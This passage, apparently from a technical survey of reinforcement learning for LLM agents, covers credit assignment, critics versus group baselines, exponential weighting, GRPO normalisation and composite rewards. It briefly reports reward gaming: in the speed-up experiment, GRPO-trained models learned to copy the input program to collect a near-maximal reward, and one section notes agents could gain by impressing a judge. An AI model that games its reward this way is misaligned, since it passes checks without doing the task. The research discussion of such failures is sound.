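At λ = 0, most of the credit for B's success moves from the malformed call to the answer. At λ = 1, the call still gets full credit, so the critic mainly improves the baseline for later steps. Both settings give each kind of call the same credit on average, but the credit is much less noisy at λ = 0 because it doesn't depend on what happened after the call. However, λ = 0 relies on the critic's predictions being right.

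The critic also assigns higher values to malformed calls than to well-formed ones. It predicts how well the behaviour policy will do after a call, and this policy usually fails to use the result of a well-formed call. A critic can therefore undervalue a good action if the agent has not yet learned to use its result.

### Comparing actions from the same state

If several runs pass through the same state, their results can replace a critic. Suppose five runs reach the same page of an online shop. Two click through to the next page and both succeed, while three buy the first item and only one of them succeeds. The average reward from this page is 0.6, so going to the next page has an advantage of +0.4 and buying the first item has an advantage of −0.27.

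GiGPO, a 2025 extension of GRPO, combines comparisons like this with the usual comparison of whole runs. It needs no extra runs. Later methods also pass information between states. *GAGPO* (2026) averages the results of all visits to a state and uses the averages as a critic's predictions. It reports better results than PPO, GRPO and GiGPO at two model sizes. GraphGPO, as *TRCA* (2026) describes it, joins the runs into a graph of states and scores each move by its relation to successful end states.

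These methods depend on states recurring, which is more likely in a small simulated shop than in open-ended research. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for GiGPO on search agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents answer difficult questions from a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO beat GRPO by 4.9 points with a 32-billion-parameter model but fell 1.6 points behind with an 8-billion-parameter one. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve browsing the web, it scored 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for GRPO. Matching on the latest observation may also group runs in which the agent has made different earlier findings, even though those findings affect what it should do next.

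### Credit from the agent's own citations

Yin and colleagues' own method, Self-Credit, gets its credit from summaries. When the history grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the earlier turns containing important evidence. It also cites turns at the end of the run. The trainer then looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same question, for instance searches that returned mostly the same documents, and adjusts the weights of cited turns as follows:

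- In a successful run, a cited turn gets extra weight, and still more if at least two successful runs and no failed run cite a similar turn.
- If a failed run cites a similar turn too, the extra weight disappears.
- In a failed run, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failed runs and no successful run cite a similar turn.

All other turns keep the run's ordinary GRPO advantage, except that summaries and final answers in successful runs also get the extra weight.

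Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 747 BrowseComp-Plus questions and tested them on 83 others. They also trained a small Gemma 4 model for GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, another set of web research tasks. The table shows the trained models' average accuracy, in percent, over three seeds. SUPO summarises the history but gives every turn the same credit. ECHO has the agent select which turns to keep and credits those turns in successful runs.

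| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.8 | 3.6 | 23.4 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 11.3 |
| SUPO | 36.9 | 32.1 | 27.2 | 6.3 |
| ECHO | 41.4 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 10.0 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 16.7 |

SUPO is the most informative comparison, because GRPO had no way to shorten its history. Self-Credit beat SUPO by 10.1 and 8.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus. The test had only 83 questions, so these leads correspond to about eight and seven questions.

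The citations alone did not produce the gain. When Yin and colleagues gave extra weight to every cited turn in successful runs, without comparing runs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, below SUPO. Removing only the larger penalties for repeated failures reduced its score to 26.5%, and the model searched excessively without committing to an answer. This may be because raising the weights in successful runs upsets GRPO's balance between successes and failures, which the larger penalties partly restore.

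### Credit from a judge

Wang and colleagues used a language model as a judge instead. For each search round in a successful run, the judge decides whether the search found new, relevant evidence and whether the agent reasoned correctly. A round counts as a contribution only if it passes both tests. The run's advantage $A$ is then shared equally among the contributing rounds:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}A\,\dfrac{n}{k} & \text{if round } t \text{ contributed},\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise},\end{cases}$$

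where $n$ is the number of search rounds and $k$ the number that contributed. In the *Search-R1* run with three searches, for example, the first two would get 1.5 times the run's advantage, and the useless third would get none. The final answer keeps the original advantage. The judge can move credit between rounds but cannot change their total, so the agent has less to gain from impressing it than it would if the judge's scores were rewards.

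The test set contained 400 questions that a 72-billion-parameter model had failed. Wang and colleagues sampled four answers per question and counted exact matches with the reference. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method averaged 31.4%, compared with 29.9% for GRPO and 30.2% for PPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 22.3%, compared with 21.0% for GRPO and 22.2% for MT-PPO, which trains a critic on rewards for individual turns. The gains are small, and the largest, 1.5 points, is equivalent to six questions. Weaker versions of the reweighting scored between 29.7% and 30.6%, with no steady trend, so some of the difference may be noise.

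This method keeps equal weights in failed runs. Wang and colleagues argue that a sensible search may fail because the collection lacks the answer, so blaming it could teach the agent to avoid such searches. Self-Credit penalises particular turns in failed runs, but only if similar turns appear in several failures and in no success. Comparing runs provides some protection against blaming a sensible search, because a single run doesn't show a judge what else might have worked.

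### Useful steps in failed expert runs

A failed run by a stronger model may contain steps that the agent being trained has not learned. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports such steps in GPT-4's attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop. GPT-4 failed about 64% of the tasks, but it often looked at further pages of results when the first page had nothing suitable. The agent being trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tended to buy something from the first page instead.

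The method restarts the smaller model from up to five points along the expert's run. If the model fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's steps up to that point probably helped, and the model trains on them along with its own successful continuation. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake between them. The model trains on a recovery from that mistake if any restart produced one, but not on the mistake itself.

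On WebShop, this raised the success rate to 58.4%, compared with 53.6% for repeated filtering with the same number of attempts per task. Adding cheaper GPT-3.5 runs raised it to 62.0%. On ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, the method reached 68.5%, compared with 62.5%. Imitating entire expert runs, including failures, did much worse than imitating only the successes on ScienceWorld (53.0% against 61.0%) and on the full WebShop data (37.2% against 46.4%). On a smaller WebShop dataset the two did equally well, perhaps because the extra examples made up for their mistakes.

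The method requires an environment that developers can reset to any point in a run, which rules out most logs from live systems. It also tries each starting point only once per round, so its results can be due to luck. Suppose the expert's steps make no difference, so the model succeeds 20% of the time from every point. The model still has a 54% chance of failing from the beginning and succeeding from at least one of five later points. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, that chance is about 9%, so the method is more reliable on tasks that the model almost never solves.

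### Why exponential weights favour gambles

As the counterexample by Štrupl and colleagues showed, exponential weights can favour the worse action when outcomes are random, and more data does not solve this. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.6, while a gamble earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble is worse on average, at 0.5. But at β = 0.2, the average weights are

$$\text{safe: } e^{0.6/0.2}\approx20.1,\qquad \text{gamble: } \tfrac12\big(e^{1/0.2}+e^{0}\big)\approx74.7.$$

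The gamble gets about 3.7 times the weight of the safe action. If μ chooses each action half the time, the target policy gambles 79% of the time, so training that achieves its objective perfectly lowers the agent's expected reward from 0.55 to 0.52.

For small variations in reward, an approximation shows how large the error is:

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{2\beta}.$$

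Exponential weighting has the same effect as adding a bonus to each action's average reward, equal to the variance of the action's reward divided by 2β. A larger β reduces this bonus, and in the example the safe action gets more weight once β exceeds about 1.2. In a long task, each unpredictable response from the environment can increase the variance and therefore the bonus.

Linear weights avoid this error because the average of $R$ is the mean reward. In the example, their target puts 45% probability on gambling. The squared loss from the previous section also fits each action's average reward before any exponential is applied, although lucky outcomes still affect a log-mean-exp baseline.

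Advantage-weighted regression has the problem when it uses observed returns, because its baseline cancels when comparing actions in the same situation. Replacing the observed return with a critic's prediction $Q(h,a)$ of the average return after taking the action fixes this. In the example, the gamble then has 0.61 times the safe action's weight, and its probability under the target is 38%. The prediction must not use the environment's reply to the action, since the reply may already show whether the gamble succeeded.

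Not all variation in reward is luck of this kind. An early action may lead to success only when the agent makes a good choice later, and a better policy can repeat that choice. It cannot make a slow database answer more often. The exact solution to the KL-regularised problem treats the two sources of variation differently:

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V(h,a,o)\big],\qquad V(h)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[e^{Q(h,a)/\beta}\big].$$

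It takes an ordinary average over the environment's replies $o$ and an exponential average over the agent's choices. Weighting whole trajectories exponentially takes an exponential average over both. The two are equivalent when the environment's replies are deterministic.

### What critics cost

A critic's errors bias the direction of training, and collecting more runs with the same critic does not remove the bias. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies high bias as a particular problem in long tasks with sparse rewards, where the critic has little to learn from.

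Training a critic can also require substantial extra computation. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on Linux terminal tasks, in runs that could exceed 300 tool calls. Their critic was a second network of the same size that took turns with the agent on the same processors. Without preparatory training, subtracting the critic's predictions added noise instead of reducing it in about half of the logged updates. After a preparatory pass over about 14,600 tasks, the critic explained 71–86% of the variation in rewards once it had settled.

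Better predictions from the critic do not guarantee a better agent. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues made the critic useful 20 updates earlier by raising its learning rate, but the agent's reward stayed flat. Wei and colleagues got a similar result on mathematics problems. Showing the critic the reference solution raised the share of variance it explained at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97, but changed validation accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

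A critic can also become stale. Suppose the agent in the four-trajectory example learns to read database results and now succeeds 60% of the time after a well-formed call. The true value at the start rises from 0.20 to 0.52, and the advantage of a well-formed call changes from −0.06 to +0.08. A critic trained only on the old runs would still estimate that advantage as −0.06 and would train the agent to avoid the calls it has just learned to use.

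### Critics or groups?

Wei and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of GRPO and PPO for agents, training a 4-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. Both methods used the same objective and at most slightly stale data. The model attempted each task 16 times under GRPO and once under PPO. The table shows the average score, in percent, on two terminal benchmarks after 200 updates. The score before training was 18.0%. Of the two versions of PPO, one relied more on the critic's predictions for later steps.

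| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, more reliance on critic | PPO, less reliance on critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped with small batches, but its advantage disappeared at the largest size. PPO with 128 attempts per update roughly matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Preparing the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, bringing PPO's total to about 141. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computation.

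To explain this, Wei and colleagues estimate how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient (1 is perfect):

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of attempts, ν measures noise, and $c$ is the limit that the estimator's bias imposes even with unlimited data. Suppose a critic has $c=0.8$ and ν = 1,000, and a group baseline has $c=1$ and ν = 4,000. The critic is better with 500 attempts (0.46 against 0.33), but the group baseline is better with 8,000 (0.82 against 0.75). The formula closely matched measurements on simulated robots, but Wei and colleagues did not test it on terminal agents. Each terminal result comes from a single training run.

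Part of PPO's lead may come from training on more varied tasks per update, not from the critic. At the smallest batch size, each PPO update used 128 different tasks, while each GRPO update used eight. Gradient measurements on mathematics problems and simulated robots suggest that smaller groups would have helped GRPO only slightly, but there were no such measurements for terminal tasks.

Yang and colleagues also chose PPO over GRPO, but on weaker evidence. Their model solved 44 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before reinforcement learning, and 46 after both 10 and 20 GRPO updates. With PPO it eventually solved 57, but after a much longer run. Wang and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO performed nearly equally at both model sizes on shorter search tasks, with at most ten rounds per task and 128 attempts per update.

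The 2026 evidence therefore favours critics when tasks are long and attempts are scarce, and groups when developers can run large batches. None of these comparisons used data more than a few updates old, so they do not show which approach works better on old logs. They also leave out the batch-mean baseline of *FlashREINFORCE*, which needs no critic and only one attempt per task, so a batch can cover more tasks, but which gives every action in a run the same advantage.

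## Reward scale: temperature, standard deviation and bounded transformations

The scale of a reward is often arbitrary, and choosing it is separate from choosing a baseline to subtract. A success can earn 1 point or 100, and a grader can score from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5, without changing which attempts are better. These changes alter the trained policy under some objectives but not others.

### What a temperature measures

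An earlier section showed that, with exponential weights, multiplying every reward by a positive constant $k$ has the same effect as dividing β by $k$. The same is true of an expected reward with a KL penalty, because $k\,\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=k\big(\mathbb{E}[R]-(\beta/k)\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$. The regression losses have the same target, so they depend on scale in the same way. With linear weights and no KL term, scaling the rewards changes only the size of the gradient, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels that change.

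The temperature β has the same units as the reward. If one trajectory's reward is higher than another's by β, its weight is about 2.7 times as large. With a β of 0.2, the weights differ sharply when rewards run from 0 to 1, but when rewards run from 0 to 0.01, the largest weight is only 5% above the smallest.

*AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in robot control, where task length and reward density change the range of the advantages. A fixed temperature can leave the weights nearly equal on one task and put almost all the weight on a single sample in another. A weight can also exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about $e^{88.7}$. For example, a reward of 1 at β = 0.01 gives a weight of $e^{100}$.

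### Effective sample size

A standard measure of how unevenly the weights fall is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of trajectories when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single trajectory dominates. A weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of that many samples. The table shows the effective sample size for ten trajectories, two of which succeed, with weights $\exp(R/\beta)$. In the last column, a grader gives one of the successes 0.8 instead of 1.

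| β | Both successes earn 1 | One earns 1, the other 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.04 |

With a reward of 0 or 1, the effective sample size cannot fall below the number of successes. A finer reward allows it to fall lower, and at β = 0.05 the model learns almost entirely from one attempt. If the updated model then generates the next batch, other ways of succeeding may disappear from the data. Developers should calculate the effective sample size separately for each task, because a batch of 100 tasks can have an effective sample size of 100 even if each task is dominated by a single attempt.

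For a large batch of $n$ trajectories, the measure also shows how far the target policy π* is from the data:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n}\;\to\;\frac{(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}=\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

This is the χ² measure of coverage from the discussion of pessimism. In the four-trajectory example, it is 4 for the even split between A and B, so the effective sample size is a fifth of the actual sample size.

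Capping the weights is the simplest remedy. A cap of 20, as in advantage-weighted regression, raises the effective sample size in the bottom right cell from 1.04 to 2.9. But both successes then have a weight of 20, so training no longer favors the better one.

Tang and colleagues instead rescale the advantages in each batch to run from 0 to 1, and use $\exp(3\hat A)$ as the weight, where $\hat A$ is the rescaled advantage. The largest weight is therefore at most $e^3$, or about 20, times the smallest. They prove that a batch of 256 always has an effective sample size of at least 46, although this doesn't guarantee that the advantages rank the actions correctly. Because the rescaling discards the batch's original range, advantages between 0.50 and 0.51 produce weights as uneven as advantages between 0 and 1, and one outlier compresses the rest into a narrow range. On 12 simulated manipulation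 tasks, the method with the same setting averaged 65.4% success, compared with 58.4% for plain imitation, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the rescaling.

A third option is to choose a limit ε on KL divergence and let the algorithm find β. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, do this for simulated robots by minimising

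$$g(\beta)=\beta\varepsilon+\beta\,\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(Q_{ij}/\beta)\Big),$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the predicted return of action $i$ in situation $j$. If every $Q_{ij}$ becomes $k$ times as large, the best β does too, and the weights stay the same. In the four-trajectory example, the limit of 1.45 that corresponds to β = 0.2 for rewards of 0 and 1 gives β = 20 for rewards of 0 and 100, with the same target. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters on 31 control tasks. All situations share one β, however, so those with the widest spread of returns use up most of the permitted change.

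### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation σ, which adjusts the scale separately for each task. Multiplying a task's rewards by $k$ multiplies both the distance and σ equally, so their ratio doesn't change. Developers can therefore mix tasks with different scoring scales without the largest scale dominating the updates.

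The division also changes how much each task counts. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

A success therefore has weight $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At a success rate of $p = 0.1$, the weights are 3 and −0.33, compared with 0.9 and −0.1 before dividing by the standard deviation.

On fresh data, subtracting the mean does not change the direction of the expected gradient, which is $\nabla p$ without the division. In a very large group, GRPO therefore follows

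$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that both versions of the objective are highest when the model solves every task, but they weight improvements before that point differently. The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is smallest when the success rate $p$ is 0.5 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

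The groups used in practice are small, which weakens this effect considerably. The table gives the expected factor relative to its value at a success rate of 0.5.

| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

In a group of eight, the smallest nonzero standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.33, when one attempt's reward differs from the other seven. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured $1/\sigma$ in five GRPO runs with groups of eight. Among groups whose rewards varied, it averaged 2.84 on the hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of 17%.

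Tasks of medium difficulty still receive the largest updates. The total weight on successes, per attempt, is $p(1-p)$ without division by the standard deviation and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. A task with a success rate of 0.5 gets 2.8 times the weight of one with a rate of 0.1 before the division, and 1.7 times after it.

With linear weights, dividing by σ affects only the balance between tasks, but with exponential weights it also changes each task's target, because the temperature becomes βσ. For a task with a 10% success rate and β = 1, dividing by σ raises the target's success rate from 23% to 76%.

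### The Dr. GRPO objection

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) called this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also removes GRPO's division by response length.

A related objection, noted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that a small standard deviation makes gradients unstable. This matters most when rewards are graded. Suppose seven attempts score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51. The eighth then has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only success among eight attempts. If the grader's scores vary by 0.01 at random, this noise gets as much weight in the update as a real success would.

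The evidence fits this explanation. In experiments on reasoning, *Part I* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and effective when rewards were highly concentrated, as on an easy dataset, but made little difference when they remained spread out. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to express its uncertainty accurately, and removing the division raised its average score across tasks by 0.06.

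*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation adapts the step size to each task, because the variance of a task's rewards is linked to the curvature of its objective. For example, if one adjustable score determines the success rate $p$ through a logistic function, the curvature is at most $p(1-p)$, which is the variance of a pass/fail reward. The objective therefore has little curvature where rewards vary little, and a larger step is safe there. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, GRPO converges faster than REINFORCE without the division. In its experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, the differences between normalisation schemes were not statistically significant.

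These arguments are compatible, since the objection is about which tasks get the most weight and the defence is about how fast training converges. Whether to divide by the standard deviation probably matters little for rewards of 0 and 1 in small groups, but the case for removing the division is stronger when rewards are graded and have a narrow spread.

### Separating the task weight from the baseline

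Methods that change the scale often change the balance between successes and failures too, which makes their results hard to interpret. *Don't Let Gains FADE* separates the two by writing the advantage as

$$A=c(p)\,(R-b),$$

where $c(p)$ sets how much a task counts and $b$ is the baseline. Dr. GRPO has $c=1$, and GRPO has $c=1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The separation is clean only on fresh data, where $b$ does not affect the expected gradient.

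The researchers varied the balance between successes and failures by multiplying Dr. GRPO's negative advantages by a constant. Giving successes more weight made the model's outputs less varied, while giving failures more weight made them more random and, beyond a point, blocked learning. They varied the task weight by multiplying all of a task's advantages by $(1-\bar R)^{\alpha-1}$, where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. With α = 2, the total weight peaks at a success rate of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Dividing by the standard deviation, by contrast, favours very easy tasks as much as very hard ones.

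FADE adjusts both during training. It sets $\alpha=(1-\hat p)/\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the recent average success rate, so the peak follows the model's current level. It increases the weight of failures only when the variety of outputs falls below a target. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programming problems that each of two models solved in one attempt and in 100.

| Weighting | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 100 attempts | 32B, one attempt | 32B, 100 attempts |
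|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Failures count double | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Harder tasks favoured (α = 2) | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

Favouring harder tasks helped the smaller model but not the larger one. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, which were not used in training, the larger model scored 41.2% with α = 2 and 58.4% with Dr. GRPO. A fixed preference for hard tasks is therefore risky. The researchers also evaluated each method at its own peak, after different numbers of updates.

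The same study trained a 35-billion-parameter software-engineering agent on runs of up to 128 turns, with data up to 48 updates old. Dr. GRPO produced the largest overall improvement but helped the hardest tasks least. The fitted curve implies that giving the original model ten times as many attempts would cut its share of unsolved tasks by about 59%. After training with Dr. GRPO, the reduction was 54%, and with α = 2 it stayed at about 59%. These comparisons don't settle whether the standard deviation is the right task weight, because they use Dr. GRPO as the reference.

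### Ranks and quantiles

Weighting actions by rank removes the reward's units. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe a version that gives the $i$-th best of $N$ actions a weight proportional to $\log((N+0.5)/i)$. With ten actions and no ties, the effective sample size is always 5.9. Any increasing transformation of the reward leaves these weights unchanged, but the weights also ignore the size of the gaps between rewards, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one.

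Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use ranks to solve a problem with regression losses, which need the soft value. They replace the reward with the share of the reference policy's attempts at the same task that score no higher:

$$R_q(\tau)=\Pr_{\tau'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(R(\tau')\le R(\tau)\big).$$

If ties are rare, the reference policy's own quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every task. The normalising constant then has an exact formula:

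$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

A given temperature β now has the same effect everywhere. At β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.77, so the target makes attempts above the 77th percentile more likely, and the best about ten times as likely. The effective sample size is about 20% of the data, and for small β this fraction is close to 2β.

Estimating $Z$ from raw rewards can require an impractical number of samples. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1. Their method still has to sample the reference policy to estimate quantiles, but it does not exponentiate the errors in those estimates. They found that more reference samples improved the results.

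The experiments covered chat and LeetCode programming problems. For LeetCode, the reward was the share of test cases passed. The method raised this share from 20.9% to 32.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimisation and 26.1% for REBEL, which fits differences in raw reward between pairs of responses. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone lowered the share to 18.8%.

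Quantiles discard the gaps between rewards and the absolute level of quality, so the best of many bad attempts still scores 1. They also suit success-or-failure rewards poorly. On a task with success rate $p$, a success has quantile 1 and a failure has quantile $1-p$. The gap is only $p$, so successes get the least emphasis where they are rare. At β = 0.1, a success has 2.7 times the weight of a failure when $p = 0.1$, but about 8,100 times when $p = 0.9$. The exact formula for $Z$ does not apply to such rewards either, so Matrenok and colleagues calculate $Z$ separately when a reward has few possible values.

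### Rewarding every threshold

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, keep the gaps but change the goal. For a reward between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$, averaged over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, averages the logarithm of that probability instead:

$$J_{\text{Tail}}(\pi)=\int_0^1\log\Pr_{\tau\sim\pi}\big(R(\tau)>t\big)\,dt.$$

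The logarithm gives more weight to levels that the policy rarely reaches. In practice, the attempts in a group that exceed a threshold share one unit of credit for it equally. With the $N$ rewards in increasing order, the weights are

$$\omega_i=\omega_{i-1}+\frac{R_i-R_{i-1}}{N-i+1},\qquad \omega_0=R_0=0.$$

The method then subtracts the group's average weight. The table compares the transformations on two groups of four attempts.

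| Transformation | Rewards 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1 | Rewards 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus mean, divided by σ | −0.82, −0.57, −0.32, 1.70 | −1.70, 0.32, 0.57, 0.82 |
| Rank weights | 0.04, 0.14, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.04, 0.14, 0.29, 0.53 |
| Quantiles within the group | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 |
| TailRL | −0.25, −0.22, −0.17, 0.63 | −0.25, 0.02, 0.07, 0.17 |

Ranks and quantiles do not distinguish the groups. Dividing by σ preserves the relative gaps within a group but discards the group's spread. TailRL keeps both and favours the best attempt more than the mean baseline does. Shifting or stretching the reward range only relabels the thresholds. If the developer also divides by the length of the range, the update stays the same.

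This emphasis on rare results matters when a mediocre strategy is easy to find. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to speed up programs. The reward was the speed-up, or 0 if the code was incorrect. At first, 23.5% of the model's attempts were correct but no faster than the original, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and a similar method without division by the standard deviation both learned to copy the input, which gave an average reward just below 1. TailRL averaged 2.92, although more of its programs were incorrect. The experiment used only fresh data, so it does not show how TailRL performs on old logs.

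Choosing a nonlinear transformation of the reward means deciding which improvements are worth most. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight than others is equivalent to applying an increasing transformation to the reward first. The quantile transformation, for example, puts the most weight on thresholds where the reference policy's scores are densest.

Converting a graded reward to pass or fail discards differences between outputs on the same side of the threshold. In an image task, Ramasubramanian and colleagues rewarded a model only when the box it drew overlapped the correct one by more than 0.5. About 78% of the trained model's boxes met that threshold, as well as TailRL did. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, 2% of its boxes passed, compared with 39% for TailRL.

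## How adding components together distorts the weights

Most agent rewards are sums of separately scored components, each with its own scale, average and spread. Developers give each component a coefficient to set how much it matters, but the coefficient alone does not determine how strongly the component affects training. In some groups of attempts, the coefficient has no effect.

### What goes into the sum

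The usual components are:

- outcome: whether the task succeeded, or the share of tests passed
- format: whether the output follows a required structure
- tool use: how well the names and arguments of tool calls match a reference
- length or cost: a penalty for long answers, or a bonus for staying under a limit
- judge score: another model's rating of qualities that are hard to check automatically

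Kulkarni and Fazli (2026), in *Video-FLAIR*, train a model to answer questions about images and videos. Their reward has seven components, including correctness, format, how much reasoning the model uses and a verifier model's score. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposer*, train a model to turn music files into editable programs. They reward how closely the program reproduces the music and how readable a judge finds the code.

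For programming tasks, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses coefficients of 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.20 for speed. Format, valid syntax and successful compilation get 0.05 each. A program that runs but fails its tests can therefore earn up to 0.70 of a possible 1.50.

### A format bonus of 0.5

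Suppose a developer adds 0.5 to the reward in the four-trajectory example whenever a trajectory's tool calls are well-formed. The rewards become 1.5 for A, 1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. This order is sensible because every success scores higher than every failure. The table shows the target policies with and without the bonus.

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Success rate | Well-formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
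| Outcome only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| With bonus, one round | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| With bonus, three rounds on new data | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| exp(5 × outcome) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| exp(5 × reward with bonus) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

With linear weights on fixed data, the well-formed failure C makes up 55% of the target, although its weight was zero under the outcome reward alone. C has a third of A's weight but is six times as common in the data, so the target contains twice as much C as A. More passes over the same data do not change these proportions.

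If each new policy generates the next batch of data, C shrinks threefold relative to A every round, and the success rate passes 0.97 after five rounds. Although the bonus is harmful in a single round on old logs, it helps over several rounds of fresh sampling because the policy concentrates on A instead of splitting evenly between A and B.

Exponential weights at β = 0.2 produce a similar result in only one round. Because $\exp((R_1+R_2)/\beta)=\exp(R_1/\beta)\exp(R_2/\beta)$, each component multiplies the weight that the others produce. The bonus multiplies the weights of A and C by about 12, and a penalty of 0.5 divides any weight by the same factor. A successful run penalized 0.5 for length and another 0.5 for an unnecessary tool call has a weight of 1, the same as a malformed failure. A developer who thinks of 0.5 as a mild penalty may therefore remove most long successes from the target.

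### Bonuses that every attempt earns

A component can still distort the weights once every attempt earns the same amount from it. If the agent always writes well-formed calls but still succeeds 20% of the time, the component adds 0.5 to every reward. With linear weights, the target's success rate then falls from 1 to 0.43, for the same reason that adding 1 to every reward lowered it to 0.33.

The coding reward above shows how large this effect can be. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs that ran without errors 81% of the time and passed every test 15% of the time. Ignoring similarity and speed, if the coefficients were linear weights on these programs, the ones that passed every test would make up only about a third of the target.

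With linear weights and no baseline, a format reward that reaches its maximum early dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) make this argument in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, but they train with a form of GRPO, which subtracts the group mean and so removes any component that is constant within a group from the advantage. Normalising exponential weights also cancels such a component.

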